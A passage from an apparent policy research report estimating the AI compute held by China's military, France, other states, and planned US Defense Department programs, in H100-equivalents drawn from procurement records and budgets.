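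A rough sum is still possible. Suppose that each of the 540 records was an order for sixteen chips and that the seller delivered all of them. At a third of an H100 for each A100 or A800, a full H100e for each H100 or H800, and a tenth for the remaining models, which are mostly older or weaker, the total is

(247 × 16 ÷ 3) + (75 × 16) + (218 × 16 ÷ 10) ≈ 2,900 H100e.

The largest contract in WireScreen's study has to be added separately. Under it, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, paid 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes. That is $116,000 per node, far too much for ordinary servers but about right for servers with eight A100s each. If the nodes are such servers, the cluster has about 3,800 chips, or 1,300 H100e. At 45,000 H100e per billion dollars for servers and networks alone, $55 million would buy 2,500 H100e.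 Either way, the cluster would have more AI capacity than all the publicly known machines of the US Defense Department, but El Capitan would be at least 17 times as powerful.

The military also rents computing power. WireScreen found that the Joint Logistics Support Force, which runs the PLA's supplies, had awarded a 20-million-yuan ($2.8 million) contract for GPU hours to Paratera, a commercial provider. At $1.90 to $2.20 per GPU hour, that would pay for about 150 H100s for a year. In July 2024, another unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide V100s or A100s. Those core hours equal about nine servers with 128 processor cores each, running for a year.

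Together, these purchases come to about 5,000 H100e. This figure is much more likely to be too low than too high, because the method misses so much. It could still be too high, because some tenders failed and others were for weaker chips than the model name suggests.

### What the notices leave out

Researchers can see only the tenders that the PLA chooses to publish. The military's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. At that rate, it would have posted about 4.5 million in the six months the study covers. Cheung analyzed several hundred tenders from this period, and dozens of them called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Most of the other notices presumably have nothing to do with AI, but nobody has read them all.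 The PLA also shows some tenders only to suppliers with security clearances, and it would most likely buy large clusters for secret work this way.

Intermediaries hide other purchases. WireScreen identified 374 companies that supplied the buyers in its records, from listed corporations to one-person shells. One switched from trading food to distributing GPUs and changed its name the same day. The records also often disguise American accelerators inside "domestic" Chinese servers, according to the full report behind WireScreen's announcement, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026). A notice for an Inspur or Sugon server may therefore be a purchase of Nvidia chips that a search for Nvidia's name would miss.

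Purchases of Chinese chips are another gap, because the largest count of named models focuses on American ones. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters couldn't independently confirm this (Taipei Times, 2025). Its own review of notices and patents found that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips, but it didn't establish how many. If PLA affiliates are now buying mostly from Huawei, the number of requests for Nvidia chips could fall while the military's total compute rises.

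The security services are harder to study than the armed forces. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, publishes almost nothing about its equipment. Police forces buy more openly, and Cheung and Lau found that police had also begun to adopt DeepSeek, though less than the military. Police also use AI to recognize faces and license plates in video, but much of this processing runs on small chips in cameras and local servers, which the count of large AI accelerators doesn't include.

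Even the chips researchers can identify may not be used for AI. In January 2024, one Cyberspace Force unit ordered A100-class servers and required them to run hashcat, a program that uses GPUs to guess passwords.

### Does the military need Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia disputes that these purchases matter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips to build its military. When Reuters asked about its findings in 2025, Nvidia said that military use of restricted products would be a "nonstarter, without support, software, or maintenance" (BusinessWorld, 2025). In response to the WireScreen study, Nvidia said that advanced AI requires about 100,000 chips, far more than the notices show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington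 export controls*.

Nvidia is right about the numbers, at least for training. Its figure of 100,000 chips happens to match the frontier-scale line, and the 5,000 H100e in the records would need about eight years to repeat Grok 4's training run. But the PLA doesn't have to train such a model, because Chinese companies train them and publish them for anyone to download. DeepSeek's best-known model, one of China's most capable of 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The sixteen H100s in that PLA laboratory's small order have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which would have been enough to run it.

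DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia-designed chips, and PLA units have since asked for those models to translate documents, analyze flight paths and command groups of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick consider this one of the main ways American chips help the PLA. The PLA got the benefit of a large training cluster without owning any of it, so even an ambitious military AI program in China may have little compute of its own.

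Huang's point about security plausibly describes what Beijing wants. Many notices in CSET's collection require domestic technology, and The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) also describes Chinese rules that favor domestic chips. But military units kept requesting Nvidia's products by name after these rules were in place, so they apparently thought the chips were worth having even without a service contract. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question because it wants permission to sell more chips to China, while CSET's researchers argue for tighter controls.

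If Huang were entirely right, the Chinese military could have at most the compute in China's own chips, about 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That would still be enough for a very large military cluster. But any Ascend chips that went to the PLA would be unavailable to Chinese AI companies, and Huawei can't make nearly enough of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

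### Tianhe, Sunway and the rankings

China's military has been building supercomputers for much longer than it has been buying AI chips. NUDT, the university with the 474-node cluster, designed the Tianhe machines. Tianhe-1A was the fastest computer in the world in 2010, and Tianhe-2 held the title from 2013 until 2016, when another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, overtook it. The Sunway line also has military roots, through the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi, one of the buyers in WireScreen's records.

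These machines are in national supercomputing centers, where civilian researchers use them for weather forecasts, aircraft design and genetics. The US government has long suspected other uses, and in 2015 it restricted sales to NUDT and several of the centers because it believed the Tianhe machines were used for nuclear weapons work. It is unclear how much of the machines' time goes to the military. Their ownership is also mixed, since the military designed them, civilian centers host them and local governments put money into them.

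The question matters less for AI because these simulation machines have little AI capacity. Tianhe-2 reached a peak of about 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic after an upgrade with accelerators that NUDT designed. Even if it could do four times as many operations at 16 bits, it would equal only about 200 H100e.

China's newest simulation machines are more than ten times faster. The latest Sunway machine, often called OceanLight, has roughly 107,000 processors, each capable of about 55 trillion 16-bit operations per second. They aren't designed for faster 8-bit work, so the conversion uses the 16-bit speed:

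107,000 × 55 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3,000 H100e.

Chinese researchers have tested very large AI models on OceanLight and reported a sustained speed of about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. At that rate, training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take 16 years. Outside observers estimate that the newest Tianhe machine reaches about 2 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. If its chips also run four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, it has about 4,000 H100e, less than a tenth of El Capitan's total.

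These figures come from research papers and outside estimates because China's supercomputer centers stopped entering their best machines in the Top500. Chinese systems held more than 200 of the 500 places in late 2019 and only about 50 by mid-2025. Neither OceanLight nor the new Tianhe was listed when it began operating. Many people link the withdrawal to American sanctions, since a high ranking tends to draw attention to a machine's suppliers. Some information still comes out because scientists who use the machines want to publish their work. In 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for a simulation on the new Sunway machine.

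A military AI cluster would leave fewer traces of this kind, because its users would have no reason to compete for prizes.

China's nuclear weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, is the closest counterpart to Livermore. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the laboratory had obtained restricted American chips from Intel and Nvidia at least a dozen times in two and a half years. But it can't legally buy a machine like El Capitan, and nothing published suggests that it has an AI cluster of that size. If its main machine resembles the new Sunway or Tianhe, it has 3,000 to 4,000 H100e.

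### Civilian data centers

The Chinese state has many ways to get computing power without buying it. Military-civil fusion, a national strategy since 2015, aims to let the armed forces use civilian technology and to open military contracts to private companies. It seems to be working in AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviewed thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 for systems that help command forces and find targets. Other CSET work found requests for DJI's drones, Unitree's robotic dogs and algorithms from the speech-recognition company iFlytek. There is much less evidence that the PLA has the use of companies' data centers than that it buys their products. The Paratera contract is one of the few known cases.

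Chinese law gives the state more power than these contracts suggest. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the government to requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has declared a mobilization. In a war, the armed forces could legally take over any data center in the country. On that basis, the whole 2 million H100e is potentially military, but so are American data centers, since the US government can require companies to put defense orders first. These laws are little evidence of who normally uses the data centers.

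State-run computing centers fall somewhere in between. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing centers" in 2023. Local governments sponsor many of the intelligent computing centers, often with Huawei's equipment, and rent them to companies and universities. The early ones were small. Wuhan's opened in 2021 with 100 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 100 H100s, and 60 centers of that size would equal about 6,000 H100s. Later ones are much bigger, but their compute is still shared.

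US officials accuse several large Chinese technology companies of ties to the military. The Defense Department added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and a White House memo that became public later that year claimed that Alibaba had helped the PLA with operations against American targets. Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. Alibaba called the memo's claims nonsense. Huawei, which has been on the list for years, also denies working for the armed forces. The Chinese government says that military-civil fusion is common practice in other countries too, and that the government doesn't require companies to break foreign laws for its intelligence services.

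The accusations and the denials are both hard to test because the US government has published little of the evidence behind the accusations. A company can also sincerely deny being a military supplier while PLA units run its free model or rent its servers through a reseller. Neither side has said how many chips are involved, so the dispute is of little use for estimating military compute.

### Three estimates

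The estimates below cover accelerators that China's armed forces, intelligence agencies and police owned or had reserved for their use at the end of 2025. They exclude shared commercial capacity and any capacity the state could requisition.

| Estimate | H100e | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | The forces have what the public notices suggest, plus one simulation machine of the newest Tianhe type |
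| Middle | 50,000 | The public notices reveal about a tenth of what the forces have |
| High | 200,000 | The forces have a tenth of all AI compute in China |

The low figure is the sum of 5,000 H100e from the procurement records and 4,000 H100e for the supercomputer, rounded up. It excludes classified tenders and Huawei chips, so it is a conservative minimum even though some of the recorded purchases probably fell through.

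The middle estimate assumes that Chinese notices reveal a tenth of the total. This is a guess, but American experience suggests that it isn't absurd. The Defense Department's published inventory accounts for less than 1,000 H100e and omits a classified cloud that may hold tens of thousands. If the Chinese notices reveal a quarter of the total, the rate Epoch AI uses for smuggling, the middle estimate falls to 20,000. A comparison with the United States also gives a lower number. The known machines of the US military and weapons laboratories, together with a generous allowance for the classified cloud, come to perhaps 100,000 H100e, or 0.7 percent of the AI compute in the United States. The same share of China's 2 million would be 14,000. The middle estimate therefore implies that China devotes a larger share of its compute to the military than the United States does. That seems likely given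 the state's influence over Chinese companies, but nobody has demonstrated it.

China could afford the compute in the high estimate, which would cost $6–10 billion at $30,000 to $50,000 per H100e. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's largest known site imply a higher cost for Chinese chips, nearly $80,000 per H100e, or about $16 billion in total. That is around 6 percent of one year's official defense budget, and China could spread the cost over several years. A stronger reason to doubt the high estimate is that chips have been scarce in China, and a tenth of the national stock would be a painful loss for its AI companies. The procurement records also contain no sign of purchases on that scale.

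A force with 200,000 H100e could put half of them into one frontier-scale cluster, but a cluster that size built from Huawei's chips would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a commercial site in Inner Mongolia that had 81,000 H100e in August 2026 and needed 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI tracked its construction building by building in satellite images. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100e would need about 210 megawatts. Smuggled B200s would be easier to hide, since 40,000 of them would do the same work on about 83 megawatts. The Supermicro employees allegedly diverted twice that many chips, so the supply could exist. But the PLA would have to obtain ten times as many chips as its largest documented cluster probably contains, and keep them running without Nvidia's help.

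## Known holdings of other armed forces

France has the best-documented military AI compute outside the United States and China, about 4,200 to 5,500 H100e, all in state-owned machines. Britain, Australia, Germany, Israel and NATO have relied more on American cloud companies, whose contracts don't show how many chips they cover. The total owned or reserved, including four other states, is probably between 6,000 and 90,000 H100e, less than half a percent of the world stock at the end of 2025.

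### Asgard

In October 2024, France's defense ministry, the Ministère des Armées (2024), announced that it had hired the American server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecom company Orange to install a classified AI supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. The machine, called Asgard, would have no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearances would maintain it. The ministry inaugurated it on September 4, 2025, according to press coverage collected in OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

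The ministry has disclosed Asgard's location, suppliers and purpose, but not its size. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, declined to give the capacity when he presented the project at an arms fair, according to C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024). The chip count comes from press reports. Journal du Net's *Supercalculateur Asgard* reports more than 1,000 Nvidia chips, "probably" B200s, with a combined speed of nearly an exaflop (10<sup>18</sup> operations per second). Natoaktual, a Czech news site, gives 1,024 chips. The two reports may not be independent, since both cite the French popular-science site Futura Sciences.

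The type of chip matters more than the exact number. Epoch AI counts 131,072 B200s as about 300,000 H100e, or 2.3 each, so

1,024 × 2.3 ≈ 2,300 H100e.

The reported exaflop fits either B200s or older chips. Divided by 1,024, it comes to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per chip. An H100 reaches that speed on 16-bit numbers, and a B200 reaches about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> on 32-bit numbers. Asgard therefore has about 1,000 H100e if its chips are the older ones, or 2,300 H100e if they are B200s.

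The ministry's announcement didn't include a price. 2,300 H100e would cost $69–115 million at $30,000 to $50,000 per H100e, which includes a new building and power supply. Servers and networks alone would cost about $50 million, at about $22,000 per H100e. The true cost is probably closer to $50 million because Asgard sits in containers on a concrete slab. Any of these amounts would be a small part of the more than €2 billion (about $2.3 billion) that France plans to spend on defense AI by 2030 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025).

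The whole budget would buy 46,000 to 77,000 H100e, less than a frontier-scale cluster, but France won't spend it all on compute. Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the ministry's defense AI agency, told the parliamentary committee that many of the programs, including work on combat drones, remain with the procurement directorate.

### What Asgard can train

Asgard, with 2,300 H100e, is far too small to train a frontier model. Repeating Grok 4's training run on it would take about 17 years, and repeating GPT-4's would take eight or nine months, during which nobody else could use the machine.

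The ministry bought Asgard for other work, and Rondepierre's agency is starting with models that analyze electromagnetic signals, such as those from radars, jammers and radios. Its Pendragon project is meant to let a unit of military robots operate autonomously as a group. Such models can be much smaller than a chatbot, and most of the difficulty is in getting good recordings, which are often secret. Asgard lets engineers train on those recordings without moving them to a commercial data center.

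Asgard can also run large models that others have trained. Journal du Net reports that each chip has at least 180 gigabytes of memory, so five chips could hold DeepSeek's 671-gigabyte model with memory to spare. The whole machine could run about 200 copies at once, which is a lot of capacity for an army that wants to analyze documents or translate intercepts.

Asgard is still tiny by commercial standards. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100e, can do in three minutes what Asgard does in a day. The French AI company Mistral plans to start its own computing platform with 18,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to NVIDIA. That would be about 45,000 H100e, some 20 times as much as Asgard. The closest match in size is an extension of Jean Zay, a civilian research supercomputer. GENCI, the agency that buys supercomputers for French scientists, opened the extension in May 2025 with 1,456 H100s.

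Asgard's chips draw up to 1.5 kilowatts each, or about 1.5 megawatts in total. Outsiders know about the machine because France wanted to advertise it. A government that wanted to hide such a machine could put it on almost any military base, and satellite pictures of cooling equipment would be unlikely to reveal it.

### France's nuclear weapons machines

It is doubtful that Asgard is the largest classified supercomputer even in France, though the ministry called it the largest in Europe. The Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), whose Military Applications Division designs the country's nuclear warheads, has EXA1-HE at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. That machine started with 477 nodes of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips (insideHPC, *Eviden Delivers 104 PFLOPS NVIDIA-Powered EXA1 HE Supercomputer for CEA*, 2024) and had 672 by October 2025 (Wiber, *CEA Supercomputing Complex Site Update*, 2025).

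Wiber, who works at the CEA, doesn't give the number of chips per node, but his figure for peak speed makes it possible to work it out. The GPUs reach 180 petaflops, or 268 trillion 64-bit operations per second for each node. An H100's matrix units peak at about 67 trillion, which is a quarter of that. So each node has four chips, and the machine has

672 × 4 = 2,688 chips, or about 2,700 H100e.

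That is at least slightly more than Asgard. The ministry's claim is true if it refers only to machines dedicated to AI, as other parts of its announcement do. EXA1-HE was built to simulate nuclear weapons, as was El Capitan, which is about 16 times as large.

EXA1-HF, the older counterpart of EXA1-HE, runs on ordinary AMD processors and has no accelerators, so an estimate based on its power draw would badly overstate its AI compute. It drew 4.96 megawatts at launch, according to Data Center Dynamics' *CEA's Military Applications Division launches EXA1 supercomputer for French nuclear weapons simulations*. At 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the estimate would be 4,000 to 6,000 H100e.

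The CEA also runs a shared computing center for classified defense work, in service since 2022 according to CEA's *CCMD*. Wiber lists 48 nodes there with four A100s each, which adds only 64 H100e.

The ministry's only other known compute runs a chatbot for its staff. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) reports that the chatbot runs on the ministry's own infrastructure and passed 100,000 users in late 2025. US Central Command had four H100s for 900 chatbot users. At the same ratio, the French system would need about 440 H100s, though many of its users probably open it only occasionally.

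Adding the four gives the French total of 4,200 to 5,500 H100e. It leaves out whatever France's foreign intelligence service owns.

### Independence with American chips

Unlike the United States, France has chosen not to rent classified capacity from cloud companies. Lecornu argued that it was unthinkable to run AI on potentially classified material on a network that wasn't completely secure. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* contrasts France's single classified site with the more distributed, cloud-heavy approach of the United States.

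France is also building its own military cloud, Arcadia, with large data centers on French soil and smaller servers for ships and command posts. Deployment is due to begin at the end of 2027, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense*. General Fabien Mandon, France's highest-ranking officer, calls it an alternative to Maven, the American military AI system from Palantir that NATO adopted in 2025.

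Asgard's chips are American, as is one of the two companies that built it. The French computer company Atos lost out on the contract, and a member of the Assemblée nationale asked the prime minister whether he would stop entrusting defense AI to a foreign company. In March 2026, the state completed its purchase of Bull, the former Atos business that builds the computers for nuclear weapons development, at a valuation of up to €404 million (AFP, *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm*, 2026). Bull built the EXA1-HE supercomputer, but with Nvidia chips.

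Buying foreign chips makes little difference to who is responsible for a declaration, because the French state owns the machine and knows what is in it. But the supplier's sales records could help an inspector check France's declaration.

### Britain, Australia, Germany and NATO

Britain has turned to American cloud companies for both intelligence and defence. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that its three main intelligence agencies, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, had hired Amazon to host classified data in Britain. Industry experts estimated the contract's value at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years. In September 2025, the Ministry of Defence agreed to a £400 million deal for an isolated version of Google's cloud.

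Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, has its own computers. Its best-known recent machine, Vulcan, has a peak of about 7 petaflops and uses AMD CPUs, so its capacity in H100e is close to zero. A newer machine could well have accelerators, as France's does.

The Australian government announced in July 2024 that Amazon would build a top-secret cloud for Australia's intelligence agencies and armed forces. It committed at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) over ten years and expected the cloud to be operating by 2027. An Australian subsidiary of Amazon, an American company, is to build the data centers in Australia, and their compute will be reserved for the government.

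BWI, the state-owned company that runs the German armed forces' IT, signed a contract with Google in May 2025 for two isolated clouds by the end of 2027. They are to run in BWI's own data centers. NATO's communications agency ordered a similar isolated Google cloud in November 2025 for a training and analysis center in Poland. Whether the servers in these deals count as owned or reserved compute depends on who holds title to them.

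These contracts put only a loose ceiling on the number of chips:

| Machine or cloud | Chips or contract value | In service | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgard (French defense ministry) | About 1,024 Nvidia chips | September 2025 | 1,000–2,300 |
| EXA1-HE (CEA) | 2,688 Grace Hopper chips | 2024–2025 | 2,700 |
| Other French machines | 192 A100s, plus the chatbot's servers | 2022 and 2024 | About 500 |
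| British intelligence cloud (Amazon) | £0.5–1 billion | Contract of 2021 | At most 47,000 |
| British defense cloud (Google) | £400 million | Contract of 2025 | At most 18,000 |
| Australian top-secret cloud (Amazon) | A$2 billion | Due by 2027 | At most 43,000 |
| German and NATO clouds (Google) | No reliable figure | Germany's due by end of 2027 | Unknown |

The ceilings assume that every dollar goes to AI compute at $30,000 per H100e, though these contracts, like the American ones, also pay for much else. Even these ceilings are all less than half the size of a frontier-scale cluster.

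### Israel

Israel's military relies heavily on shared compute. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the whole Israeli government, including the armed forces. The military also uses Microsoft's cloud. The Associated Press found in February 2025 that the military's use of AI tools from Microsoft and OpenAI had been nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. That growth can't be converted into a number of chips without knowing the starting level.

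In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stored 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft data centers, mostly in the Netherlands and partly in Ireland. The data included recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The following month, Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli defense ministry unit. Storing recordings takes few AI chips, so the case adds little to the count. But it shows that the owner of the computers can cut off a military that rents them, which nobody could have done to France with Asgard.

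### Russia, India, South Korea and Japan

Russian officials have claimed that the computers at the National Defense Management Center, the military headquarters in Moscow that opened in 2014, run at 16 petaflops. Processors of that time had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, so even if the claim is true, the original machines would equal fewer than 100 H100e. Russia may have bought better chips later, although Western export controls have made that harder since 2022. China's experience suggests that determined buyers can still get some.

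India has set aside about ₹1 billion a year (roughly $12 million) for its Defence AI Project Agency. If all of that went to computing, it would buy 240 to 400 H100e a year. South Korea opened a defense AI research center in April 2024, and Japan's defense ministry adopted its first AI policy in July 2024, but neither step implies any particular amount of compute.

### Who would have to declare a cluster abroad

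The Microsoft case involves three countries. The building is in the Netherlands, its owner is American, and one of its users was the Israeli military. A declaration rule could place the duty on any of them:

- If the duty follows territory, Microsoft reports the site to a Dutch regulator.
- If it follows ownership, Microsoft reports it to an American one.
- If it follows use, Israel reports the part that its military rents.

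The first two rules would produce a figure for the whole site. The third would be much harder to apply, because the Dutch government might not know that the site had a foreign military customer. If Israel could also claim an exemption for its own use, the Netherlands would have to trust the claim or ask Microsoft to reveal what a client was doing. The simplest solution is to make the company that owns the chips declare them where they are, whoever rents them.

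That works less well for reserved compute. Suppose Australia exempts its top-secret cloud, but the United States requires American companies to declare their clusters worldwide. Amazon would have to tell the US government about a cluster that Australia wanted to leave undeclared. Australia might not mind telling a close ally, but it would probably object if the United States passed the figure on to an international body. The exemption would protect the cluster only if both governments granted it. If each government treated the cluster as the other's responsibility, nobody would declare it.

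NATO isn't a state, so a treaty would have to specify whether NATO, Poland as the host country, or the owner of the servers must declare the cloud at the Polish center.

State-owned clusters can have foreign users too. Helsing, a defense company founded in Germany, has reserved time on Asgard. An owner-based rule still works here, since France declares or exempts the machine regardless of who uses it. The boundaries of a site are less clear. Wiber describes the CEA's weapons computers and its open-science center as two facilities on one site, run by a single team. The open-science center has added 24 megawatts of power for Alice Recoque, a European research supercomputer due in 2026. After allowing for cooling, that would power about 14,000 to 24,000 H100e of modern AI chips. If France could exempt the whole site because weapons work takes place there, its declaration might leave out several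 times as much compute as its military owns.

### The total

The sum below covers France, Britain, Australia, Germany, Israel, Russia, India, South Korea, Japan and NATO. It includes capacity under contract but not yet running, and excludes shared commercial capacity.

| Part of the total | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| French state machines | 4,200 | 4,900 | 5,500 |
| Reserved or isolated clouds of Britain, Australia, Germany and NATO | 1,400 | 14,000 | 48,000 |
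| Machines owned by seven other states | 0 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
| **Total H100e** | **about 6,000** | **about 33,000** | **about 90,000** |

The three columns count a hundredth, a tenth and a third of the cloud contract money as spending on AI compute. Germany's and NATO's contracts are each assumed to be worth £400 million, the same as Britain's, which may be too high for NATO's. For each of the seven listed states other than France and Australia, the middle column includes an Asgard-sized machine of 2,000 H100e, and the high column includes 5,000 H100e, about as much as France owns.

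The middle and high estimates are therefore mostly guesswork. France claims to have the largest classified AI machine in Europe, which is some evidence that Britain and Germany had nothing much bigger in 2025, but the French ministry may not know what its allies keep secret. Countries not on the list, such as Turkey and the Gulf states, would add to the total.

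## New computing capacity planned for the US military

Under a $29.5 billion plan called AI Arsenal, the Defense Department wants to build at least ten times as much AI compute as the US armed forces and nuclear weapons laboratories are publicly known to own. As of November 19, 2026, Congress had provided none of the money. Two other plans depend less on Congress because companies would pay for them. Amazon has promised up to $50 billion for its government cloud regions, and private developers want to build commercial data centers on Army and Air Force bases. The military would use only part of each, and nobody has published how much.

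| Plan | Who pays | Status in November 2026 | H100e if completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | Defense Department, $29.5bn | Requested, not funded | 590,000–980,000 |
| Two related budget lines | Defense Department, $16.5bn | Requested, not funded | No separate estimate |
| Amazon's government regions | Amazon, up to $50bn | Announced in November 2025 | 1.0–1.6 million, classified part unknown |
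| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | Conditionally selected in March 2026 | Perhaps 540,000, Army's part unknown |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | Conditionally selected in March 2026 | Perhaps 470,000, Army's part unknown |
| Five Air Force bases | Private developers | Land offered for lease | No estimate |
| Nine more Army sites | Private developers | Offered in November 2026 | No estimate |

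### What AI Arsenal would build

AI Arsenal would end the department's practice of "funding scattered clusters" of GPUs, according to budget documents cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. "Scattered clusters" fairly describes what the department has now, such as the 28 H100s that Central Command hoped to have and the 72 GPUs in Monterey. The department would instead build hardened data centers at several sites simultaneously and fill them with an "initial fleet" of GPUs and AI supercomputers. Each data center would be accredited as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a space secured for work with top-secret intelligence.

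The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Defense Department's newer name, describes a "strategic training core", regional computing centers next to the combatant commands in the United States and abroad, and small computing units in containers for use in the field. The training core is most likely to hold a frontier-scale cluster. The regional centers and containers would presumably run finished models close to their users.

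This capacity would not be only for the military. An official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government. The government also would not own all of it. The overview allocates an unspecified share of the money to facilities that contractors own and operate, where the government would reserve compute.

### How the $4.2 billion line fits in

The 2027 budget also contains a $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. It is easy to mistake this for part of AI Arsenal, or for the whole of the department's plan. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* treats it as the price of the entire foundation for military AI and notes that the line had no funding in 2025 or 2026. But the Department of War overview lists three separate items under the same heading:

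| Item | Amount | Type of money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal, Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5bn | Procurement |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2bn | Procurement |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3bn | Operation and maintenance |
| **Total** | **$46.0bn** | |

The $4.2 billion is therefore in addition to the $29.5 billion, and would go to the agency that runs the department's networks, along with another $12.3 billion. The $46 billion in some news reports is the sum of all three.

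The overview doesn't explain what each item would buy. *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, says the $29.5 billion is for supercomputers and AI chips, the $12.3 billion is for building and upgrading data centers, including their cooling, power supply and secure rooms, and the $4.2 billion is for modular data centers, cabling and encryption devices. RIA Novosti says the article is based on the Pentagon's budget documents.

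This account is plausible as arithmetic. At Epoch AI's ratio of $26 billion for servers and networks to $12 billion for everything around them, $29.5 billion of servers would need

$29.5 billion × 12 ÷ 26 ≈ $13.6 billion

of buildings and equipment, which is close to $12.3 billion. However, the passage that DefenseScoop quotes from the budget request includes the construction of the data centers in AI Arsenal itself. The department's own wording deserves more weight than a foreign news agency's summary. The two accounts could also both be partly right, if AI Arsenal pays for new sites and the $12.3 billion mostly upgrades old ones.

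### What $29.5 billion would buy

The answer depends on whether the money has to cover buildings:

| What $29.5 billion covers | Rate | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data centers | $30,000–50,000 per H100e | 590,000–980,000 |
| Complete data centers, if secure ones cost twice as much | $60,000–100,000 per H100e | 295,000–490,000 |
| Servers and networks only | 45,000 H100e per $1 billion | 1.3 million |

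The first row is the best estimate because it follows the department's description and uses published costs. A rougher assumption of $20,000 to $30,000 per H100e would give 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e, but no published estimate supports a cost as low as $20,000 per H100e for a complete data center. Colossus 2, among the cheapest sites by Epoch AI's figures, costs about $32,000 per H100e.

Prices could still fall that far before the department buys any chips. Each new generation of Nvidia's chips has done more arithmetic per dollar. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the $46 billion a "multi-year" investment. If the department spent half the money in 2029, and a dollar bought twice as much compute by then, the estimate in the first row would rise by half, to between 890,000 and 1.5 million H100e. The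 increase would help the department less than it seems, since other buyers would be getting the same chips.

At $35–60 billion per gigawatt, the sites would together need 490 to 840 megawatts of IT power, less than Colossus 2 alone uses. The department could divide the compute evenly among six to ten sites and still have about 100,000 H100e at each, but a cluster of that size will be further behind the frontier by the time the buildings are ready.

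Companies that already build such sites routinely spend this much. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion or so of capital spending for 2026. AI Arsenal would cost 4 percent of that, or about 15 days of their spending.

### The reconciliation bill

All $46 billion is in the $350 billion of defense funding that the administration asked Congress to pass through reconciliation. It requested another $1.1 trillion through regular appropriations. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority, with no possibility of a filibuster, so the party in control can pass them alone if its members agree.

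AI Arsenal is unusually likely to lose its funding if the reconciliation request fails. Many weapons have some money in the regular budget and more in the reconciliation request, so they would survive. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that AI Arsenal has nothing in the regular budget. Even Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project, has $400 million there.

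The same report, updated on September 3, shows no money for AI Arsenal in the defense bills from the House, the Senate Armed Services Committee or the House Appropriations Committee. Those bills dealt with the regular budget, in which the administration had asked for no money for the program, so the omission doesn't mean that lawmakers had examined the plan and rejected it.

But the House Appropriations Committee objected to the reliance on reconciliation, calling it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs its defense subcommittee, told Air Force officials in April that he would put their priorities in the regular budget or in a supplemental request for the war with Iran.

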